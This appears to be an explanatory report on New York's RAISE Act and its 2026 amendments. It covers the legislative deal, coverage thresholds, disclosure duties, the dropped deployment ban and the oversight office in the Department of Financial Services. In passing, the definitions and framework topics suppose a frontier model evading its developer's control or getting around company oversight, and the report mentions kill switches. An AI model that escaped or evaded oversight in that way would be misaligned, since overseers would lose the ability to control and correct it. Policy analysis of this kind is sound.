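# New York's RAISE Act after the December 2025 amendments: who oversees and who enforces

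## The December 2025 deal and how it became law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. From 1 January 2027, the companies that develop these models must publish certain information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The biggest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with a state office and help pay for administering the law. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does something such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

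Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, could sign or veto the bill, and she used that power to renegotiate its contents. The new office that will run the Act is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Attorney General Letitia James, the state's chief lawyer, is elected separately from the governor and can sue developers for penalties. Under the bill the legislature first passed, developers would have reported safety incidents to her, but the December 2025 deal moved that reporting to DFS.

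### How a governor signs one text and gets another

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she had already agreed to replace most of it. New York routinely does this through a chapter amendment, a second law that changes a bill the governor has just signed. The name comes from the state's practice of numbering each new law as a chapter of that year's laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the process. The governor negotiates changes with the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, then signs the original bill as passed. In return, the leaders introduce a separate bill containing the changes, which can range from technical repairs to a serious weakening of what the legislature voted for.

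The governor's leverage comes from timing. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that a New York governor has ten days to act on a bill that reaches her while the legislature is in session and thirty days when it is not. If she does nothing by the end of the year, the bill dies by "pocket veto". Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but it reached Hochul only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The sponsors then had a few weeks to reach a deal or risk ending the year without a law.

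When the governor signs a bill, an agreed chapter amendment is still only a promise, because the legislature has not yet voted on it. For three months, New York had on its books a version of the RAISE Act that neither the governor nor the legislative leaders meant to keep.

### The negotiation

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. In his original memo, according to MultiState, Bores asked AI companies to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Amendments made before the bill passed removed the outside audit and the whistleblower protections. Bores said of the whistleblower protections that his office believed New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in question.

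The June text (the "signed bill", since Hochul later signed it) prohibited a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself determined that release would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies and investors fought the bill. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued on constitutional grounds in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills like those in New York and California risk burdening interstate commerce, because their costs fall well outside the state and far outweigh the benefits inside it. The firm invests in AI companies and was arguing in its own interest, though that does not determine whether the constitutional argument is correct. Andrews also cites a November 2025 CNBC report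 that Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee, would target Bores in his campaign for the US Congress. The committee called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), puts the opponents' spending at "millions" but gives no breakdown.

Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the bill. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), her version was nearly verbatim SB 53, the frontier AI transparency law that California had enacted that September. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused the California text. The talks seemed to stall. Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, and the legislators could not accept such a large retreat.

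The stalemate ended with a compromise in which California's text became the base and the legislative leaders negotiated additions to it. Their clearest gain was on incident reporting. SB 53 and Hochul's proposal gave companies fifteen days to report and, according to City & State, required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The agreed text restored the legislature's 72-hour deadline and counts it from when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The leaders also obtained a new developer-funded office in DFS with broader authority than California's law provides. Some changes involved only a word or two. A developer's safety plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" risks, where Hochul's draft required it to describe how the company "approaches" them.

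The sponsors did not win back the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also lost the test that would have determined which companies the law covers by their spending on computation. The agreed text uses revenue instead. City & State points out that many AI developers run on investors' money and earn little, and that the computing test would have covered Chinese companies with lower revenue. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers. Maximum penalties fell to a tenth of their former level.

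### Who won

Hochul presented the amendments as a fix to the bill. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she wrote that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In her announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she stressed that New York was building on California's framework and so creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

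Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, told City & State that the legislature had passed "the strongest law in the country" while the industry was trying to write its own rules. Bores, the other sponsor, said that they had moved the bill beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was a first step rather than a ceiling.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each side compares the deal with a different baseline. The deal is a large retreat from the June text, because it removed the one provision that could have stopped a release, but it is a modest advance on SB 53. Berman and Oberfield, both practising lawyers, wrote that New York's law does not go substantively further than California's, which understates the 72-hour deadline and the office's power to make rules. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) is more accurate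 in describing "minor but meaningful" differences within an overwhelming convergence. Calling New York's law the "strongest in the country" was also generous on one point, even in December 2025, since California's AI law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not.

The companies' reaction fits the reading that the deal moved New York's law toward California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the final deal, and both told *The New York Times*, Andrews reports, that similar laws in two large states are good for policy overall. Both had to prepare for California's law anyway, and complying with a near-copy in New York costs much less than complying with a different law would have.

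The two announcements differ on who enforces the law. In the New York State Senate release, the sponsors say that the DFS office will "enforce the law". In her announcement, Hochul calls it an oversight office and leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General. The law's text is closer to Hochul's version, except that the office can impose penalties itself in registration matters.

### The dates

Mondaq (2026) gives the sequence after signature, and the remaining dates come from the sources already named:

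- 12 June 2025: both houses pass the RAISE Act as S6953-B/A6453-B.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs it, with the chapter amendment agreed.
- 6 January 2026: legislators introduce the chapter amendment, the day before the new session opens.
- 11 March 2026: the amendment passes the second chamber.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendment.
- 1 January 2027: the law takes effect.

Section 2 of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the signed bill had created, and replaces it with a new article 44-B, sections 1420 to 1429 (the "amended Act"). Section 3 changes the effective date from "the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law" to 1 January 2027.

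The signed bill was due to take effect 90 days after 19 December 2025, on 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing it until 27 March. On a literal reading, the bill was in force for those eight days. This does not affect what developers must do from 2027. The old text and its repeal now take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027, so only the amended Act will apply from then.

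### Telling the two texts apart

Much of what lawyers and journalists wrote about the RAISE Act between December 2025 and March 2026 summarises provisions that the amendment repealed. The original and amended texts have the same name, article number and 72-hour deadline, so none of these shows which text a source describes. The features below, taken from MultiState's comparison and the amendment, are the quickest way to tell.

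| Feature | Signed bill | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bill number | S6953-B/A6453-B | A9449 |
| Start date | Ninetieth day after signature | 1 January 2027 |
| Harm in view | "Critical harm": 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Developer's plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
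| Ban on releasing a model the developer finds unreasonably dangerous | Yes | No |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney General | The office in DFS |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some accounts of the deal get the enforcement date or the agency wrong. Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the signature, correctly give the lower penalties and the role of DFS but say the law becomes enforceable in ninety days. Andrews gives the correct 2027 date, but both Andrews and City & State place the new office in the "Department of Finance", which is New York City's tax collector and has no role in the Act.

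Some descriptions of the law reflect even earlier versions of the bill. S&P Global writes that the law creates "audit and transparency requirements". The bill as introduced required an outside audit, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the June vote. Under the amended Act, a large developer has the weaker duty of describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

MultiState also used the word "final" prematurely in January 2026, when the amendment was a newly introduced bill that neither chamber had passed. MultiState's summary turned out to match the enacted text on the points in the table. The safest source for the wording is the state's official online code, whose pages for article 44-B, dated 3 April 2026, contain the amended Act.

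### The federal challenge

Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York's Rewrite* puts her proposal to rewrite the bill at nearly the same time, so the last round of bargaining in Albany took place around the time of the order. Bores claimed at the signing that New York had "defeated" Trump's attempt to stop the law by executive action. That claim was premature, although nothing has yet disproved it.

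According to the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's order directs the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national AI policy, and to withhold certain federal broadband money from states that have such laws. Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that, despite the order, state requirements stay in effect until someone successfully challenges them in court or Congress passes a law that overrides them (lawyers call this preemption).

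The Justice Department acted first, when Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise illegal.

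The Commerce Department was slower. Its list was due on 11 March 2026, but in June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that the department had yet to publish it. Two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, suggested laws for the department to examine, including the RAISE Act, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. S&P Global quotes their complaint that the act's breadth makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Listing the act would put broadband money at risk and, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), flag it to the task force for possible litigation.

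So far the lawsuits have been against Colorado. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent on state AI regulation.

The Justice Department's own complaint in the Colorado case rested on the Equal Protection Clause and the claim that Colorado was compelling discrimination by race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The RAISE Act has no comparable provision, but two of xAI's arguments would apply to it more easily. The first is that compulsory disclosures are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The second, which Perault and Ramaswamy had also made against New York's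 bill, is that a state may not place excessive burdens on commerce beyond its borders. New York's drafters limited the amended Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and MultiState thinks that this could help in court. It might help a little, but the clause excludes very few of the models that matter, because almost any widely available model operates in part in New York.

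As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a lawsuit against the RAISE Act by the Justice Department or anyone else. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a 29 November review of the year's preemption fights, names the suits over Colorado's law and none over New York's. It lists the main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, "none of them a statute". In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

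Congress could change that by passing the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those obligations make up most of what the RAISE Act does. Trahan's office told Saxena in September that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

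After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan changed her approach to the bill. Her 19 November outline turns it into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She has not released the full text.

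A floor would be much better for New York than the July version, but it would leave open who decides which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline might qualify as more protective. Its rules on outside review probably would not, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would make developers submit to independent verification organisations and the amended RAISE Act has no such requirement. If the comparison runs provision by provision, New York could keep some parts of its law and lose others.

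State officials are preparing for 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the DFS office has opened registration for large developers. On 17 November, James announced a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

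## Who is covered and what they must publish

The amended Act divides developers into two classes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with almost no revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on each model it releases and tell the state about serious incidents, although the Act's penalties apply only to large developers. Some news reports, including Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, wrongly treat the revenue threshold as the test for whether the law applies at all.

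### The coverage test

Coverage depends first on the model. *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and able to adapt to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies afterwards, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by stopping its first run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training later. A company that has begun training a model and intends to pass 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer.

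The wording is less clear about companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a company downloads a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few days. The adapted model probably counts as a frontier model, since the original training run counts toward its total. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and this company has used only a small fraction of it, so the better reading is that it is not a frontier developer.

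The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that sells access to customers in New York therefore meets this requirement wherever it has its headquarters. The requirement does not cover a model that a developer trains in another state and uses only in-house there. If staff in a New York office started using that model, it would probably be operating partly in New York.

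The revenue test decides only whether a frontier developer is large. It counts the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The revenue does not have to come from AI or New York, so a retailer's small AI subsidiary would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. The Act uses the calendar year, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to calculate the figure separately.

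The Act's exceptions are narrow. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI (a consortium of universities, industry and government that Hochul created) and a related institute. The signed bill had exempted academic research at any accredited university. Under the amended wording, a Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and offered it in New York would have to comply. Government agencies also fall outside the Act, because its definition of a "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

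National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to keep a coverage memorandum that records their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, New York connections and any exception they rely on. This seems sensible, because the Act itself does not require developers to publish their computing totals, and outsiders would have trouble estimating a total close to the threshold.

### A worked example

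Larkmoor, an invented company in Boston, finishes training a general-purpose language model with 8 × 10^25 operations in early 2027 and starts selling access to it, including in New York. The model is below the threshold, so the Act requires nothing of Larkmoor.

In June 2027 Larkmoor decides to improve the model with a long run of reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10^25 operations. This will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so Larkmoor becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run. If it had planned the extra training from the start, it would have been a frontier developer from the first day. It releases the improved model in September and must publish a basic transparency report no later than the release.

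Larkmoor had revenue of $310 million in 2026, so it is not a large frontier developer at any point in 2027, even after its revenue for that year passes $500 million in October. It ends 2027 with revenue of $620 million and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The Act gives it no grace period, so it needs a published frontier AI framework that day, probably before its accountants have closed the books for 2027. It does not have to redo the September report, because large developers must provide the extra contents only when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

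If Larkmoor's revenue then falls to $450 million in 2028, the company stops being a large developer on 1 January 2029, even though its models are no less dangerous.

An acquisition could speed this up. If a company with $3 billion in revenue bought control of Larkmoor in July 2027, the buyer would become an affiliate, and its 2026 revenue would probably count at once. The text is unclear on whether the two companies must already have been affiliates in 2026 for that revenue to count, so a cautious buyer would assume that it does.

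### How the three texts compare

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text Hochul signed in December 2025, with SB 53 and the amended Act. The California column uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of that law.

| | Signed bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | Same as SB 53 |
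| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | Included above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Developer | Over $100 million in total computing cost on frontier models | Every frontier developer, with more duties above $500 million in group revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Link to the state | At least partly in New York | None stated | At least partly in New York |
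| University research | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt in New York only |
| Harm | Critical harm: 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
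| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |

New York copied California's definitions almost word for word. For example, the definition of catastrophic risk in New York's section 1420 matches the one in Counsel Stack's copy of the California code, including the list of crimes. The two states' definitions may diverge, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. New York has no such process, though the DFS office can suggest changes to the law in its annual reports from 2028.

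Replacing computing cost with revenue changed which companies bear the heavier duties. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training and earned $20 million would have carried every duty in the signed bill, but under the amended Act it carries only the basic ones. The cost test was based on the price of a model's final training run at average US cloud rates, so fewer models of a given size would have passed $100 million as computing became cheaper. The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will instead cover more companies as that much computing becomes affordable.

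Replacing "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" lowered the number of victims required and changed which events count. Under the signed bill, a model acting without meaningful human intervention could cause critical harm through conduct amounting to almost any serious crime. The amended Act lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model autonomously committed arson that destroyed $2 billion of property, the event would have counted under the signed bill but might not under the amended Act. But the amended Act adds cases where a model evades the control of its developer or user, whether or not it commits a crime.

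The amended Act's test for harm is also easier to meet where a person misuses a model. The signed bill attributed such harm to the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that the amended Act drops the language about probable consequences and substantial factors. It requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. The Act excludes risks from information already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage, so a model that caused a stock market crash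 would not meet the $1 billion test on that ground alone.

### The dropped ban on deployment

The most important provision the amendments removed was a sentence in section 1421 of the signed bill. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". The ban applied whether or not the developer judged the release too dangerous, so the Attorney General could have sued a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe.

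A court applying the ban would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. That is much closer to the ordinary test for negligence than to strict liability, which means liability without fault. An earlier chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) therefore overstates the ban by listing it under "strict liability".

The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, because the signed bill's definition of "deploy" included any such use except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company could have broken the law by running its business on a dangerous model that it had never sold. The amended definition covers only making a model available to third parties.

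Several supporting provisions went too:

- A large developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".
- It had to keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.
- Its protocol had to make senior staff responsible for compliance.
- A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. The amended definition of a frontier developer turns on who trained the model, so a buyer that has trained no frontier model of its own may now fall outside the Act.

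The ban best illustrates the lack of specificity that Hochul gave as her reason for the rewrite. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the signed bill never quantified how much risk was unreasonable, and developers had no official test for it. A company could have spent heavily on safety, released a model in good faith and learned from a court years later that it had broken the law. Such a ban may also discourage honest testing, because every alarming result becomes evidence against the company that recorded it.

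The other main reason was consistency with California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to mirror SB 53. California had already had the same dispute over SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53 that originally contained a similar prohibition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

Supporters of keeping the ban can reply that disclosure does not stop a developer from doing something dangerous. Under the amended Act, a developer could publish an assessment showing a serious risk of mass casualties and release the model the same day without breaking any rule in the Act, as long as its own framework allowed the release. The sponsors thought such risks were close. Their New York State Senate press release on the passed bill cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan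 the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the Senate vote on the bill as near-unanimous.

The American Prospect connected the removal of the ban with the change from a "protocol" to a "framework" that describes a developer's general approach. The comparison is fair because the signed bill required a protocol to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. A framework has to describe what the developer does, but the Act sets no standard for whether that is enough.

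Supporters of the amended Act can answer in part that a large developer must comply with its own framework. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of risk and then does so, the Attorney General can sue. But the company chooses that level and can raise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. The Act also leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so people can still sue for negligence, though normally only after they have been harmed.

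The reasonable complaint about vagueness was a better argument for defining "unreasonable risk" than for deleting the ban. Courts routinely apply reasonableness standards to dangerous products, and the legislature could have let DFS define adequate testing. Instead, the amendment includes a statement of legislative intent that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the new article makes due care a duty.

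Hochul has since shown some interest in rules that go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, according to Infobae, she said the state was considering kill switches, emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. The amended Act does not require them.

### Audits and employee protection

Law firms disagree about whether the signed bill required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. It did neither.

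Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the "original RAISE Act" included an annual independent audit that the amendment removed. An alert by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, republished by Mondaq in December 2025, lists the audit among the law's requirements. Jones Walker, another firm, writes that the statute prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose dangerous activities.

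The signed bill has six sections, on definitions, transparency, violations, other duties, scope and severability. None mentions disclosures by employees. The only yearly check the bill requires is the developer's review of its own protocol.

The confusion almost certainly comes from an earlier draft. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as first printed in March 2025, numbered S6953 without the "B", required a large developer to have a third party audit its compliance each year and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. A separate section protected employees who reported an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", and Jones Walker's summary uses nearly the same words. In Davis Wright Tremaine's version, the audit report goes to the state's homeland security division, which the March draft does not mention, so that firm may have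 worked from the version between March and June.

The amendment therefore had no audit requirement or whistleblower protections to remove, and it did not add any. The Paypers reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits from the start of 2027, so a company that also operates in Illinois will need one anyway.

### What every frontier developer must publish

The publication duties are in New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026). Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items:

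- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

This is a light burden, since a developer can include the information in a system card or model card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. None of the seven items concerns safety directly. Models kept in-house need no report. Nor does a model that was on the market before 1 January 2027, unless the developer later deploys a substantially modified version.

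The Act also prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who honestly believed a careless claim would not have a defence.

False or misleading statements are the one area where the amended Act is tougher than the signed bill in important ways. The signed bill prohibited only knowing falsehoods and omissions in or about the documents it required. The amended rule does not require knowledge that a statement is false or misleading, and it is not limited to official documents, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature. It covers fewer subjects, since the statement must concern catastrophic risk, and it does not mention omissions,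 though leaving out an important fact can make a statement misleading.

### What large developers must add

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. The Act makes the frameworks compulsory and lets the Attorney General enforce a company's compliance with its own framework.

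The framework must cover ten topics, which fall into three groups.

Four of the requirements concern risk assessment. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and mitigations. It must also explain how it reviews these assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

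Three topics concern security and things going wrong: protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and managing catastrophic risk from internal use. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The risk from internal use includes the possibility that a model will get around the company's own oversight.

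The other three concern how the company runs the framework: the use of national, international and industry standards, the criteria for updating the framework, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it.

California's law covers the same ten topics, but it uses "approaches" where New York's uses "handles", and it omits "in detail". Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference, or may modestly suggest that New York expects more about actual operations. The phrase "in detail" seems more likely to matter, because it gives the Attorney General a basis for arguing that a vague framework does not comply. A company can still use one document in both states if it writes to New York's standard.

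Even a detailed framework may describe weak practices. Gluck points out that neither state requires any specific test. The Act also does not require a developer to commission a third-party assessment of any particular model. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a practitioner, Borgia, who sees many conceptual similarities between the framework and the signed bill's protocol but thinks the framework emphasizes risk assessment and mitigation more. The list of topics does show that emphasis, but it does not make up for the lack of a standard of adequacy.

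A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. Andrews observes that the final law no longer requires a company to publish its safety plan before releasing a model. A large developer should have a framework online at all times, so the first version will usually be published before the next model release. The thirty-day window matters more, because a company could loosen its framework, release a model under the looser rules the next day and publish the change four weeks later.

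At each deployment, large developers must also include in their transparency report a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Gluck's 2026 chart lists assessments of risk from internal use among the report's required contents, but under the Act large developers send summaries of these to the DFS office confidentially, through a separate procedure.

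Large developers also have some control over when a new report is due. In its framework, each developer must explain how it decides that it has changed a model enough to require one. A company that updates its models every few weeks could set that threshold quite high, and the Act has no definition of "substantially modified" to check it against.

Finally, a large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

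### Redactions

Any frontier developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The signed bill had the same basic arrangement, except that a developer had to give the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to its protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The amended Act keeps the five-year retention rule but gives state officials no corresponding right to see what a company has redacted from its framework.

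## The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

The amended Act creates its oversight office in only one sentence, in the definitions. Section 1420, as published in the New York State Senate's online code, describes an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent of financial services, the department's head, and "is tasked with implementation of this article". The article does not name the office, set its size, give its director a term or require any particular expertise. The superintendent, whom the governor appoints, will therefore decide most of how the office works.

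"Implementation" could mean anything from processing forms to inspecting laboratories. The office's specific powers are narrower, and nearly all of them concern information.

### The office's powers

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out most of the office's powers. *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) covers registration, and *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) covers the power to make rules.

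| Power | Section | Must or may |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents | 1422(1) | Must |
| Receive large developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and limit who sees them | 1422(2) | Must |
| Review incident reports from developers | 1422(4) | Must |
| Review incident reports from the public | 1422(4) | May |
| Pass reports and summaries to other government bodies | 1422(5) | May, but must consider the Attorney General |
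| Produce an annual report from 2028 | 1422(7) | Must |
| Accept federal standards in place of New York's incident reporting rule | 1422(8) to (10) | May |
| Keep and publish a list of registered large developers | 1428(6) | Must |
| Fine companies for registration failures, after notice and a hearing | 1428(5) | May |
| Adopt regulations | 1429 | May |

The office's required tasks are mostly receiving and reading documents. It must review every incident report from a developer, but the Act does not define "review" or say what should follow one. The office does not have to investigate the incident, warn the public or tell the developer to change anything.

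The power to accept federal standards is more unusual. Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious AI incidents within 48 hours. The office could adopt a regulation designating that guidance if its reporting standards were at least substantially equivalent to New York's and it aimed to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could then tell the office that it would follow the federal guidance instead. Meeting the federal standard would count as meeting New York's, though the developer would have to send the office a copy of each federal report at the same time. Failing to meet it would violate New York law, even though the guidance was voluntary under federal law. If the federal standard later became too weak, the office would have to revoke the designation.

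From 1 January 2028, the office must also send an annual report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two legislative committees on technology. The report must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes to the Act it recommends. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

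Developers will be hard to keep anonymous in the report because few companies train models this large and some of their failures reach the press. If the office reviews only two incidents in 2027, even a bare total might identify the developers, so cautious officials may write very little. Section 1422 does not require the office to publish the report, but the state apparently intends to release it, since WRFA, a western New York radio station that relayed the state's September announcement, calls it an "annual public report". The recommendations may matter more than the figures because they give the office a formal way to ask the legislature for powers it lacks.

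### Making rules under section 1429

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the article. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that these would help safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. Examples include providing further information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

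The phrase "may consider" probably means that the office may adopt new reporting requirements once it has made the necessary finding. Read literally, it only lets the office think about such requirements, which an agency can do without permission. A developer could still rely on the literal reading to challenge a new rule.

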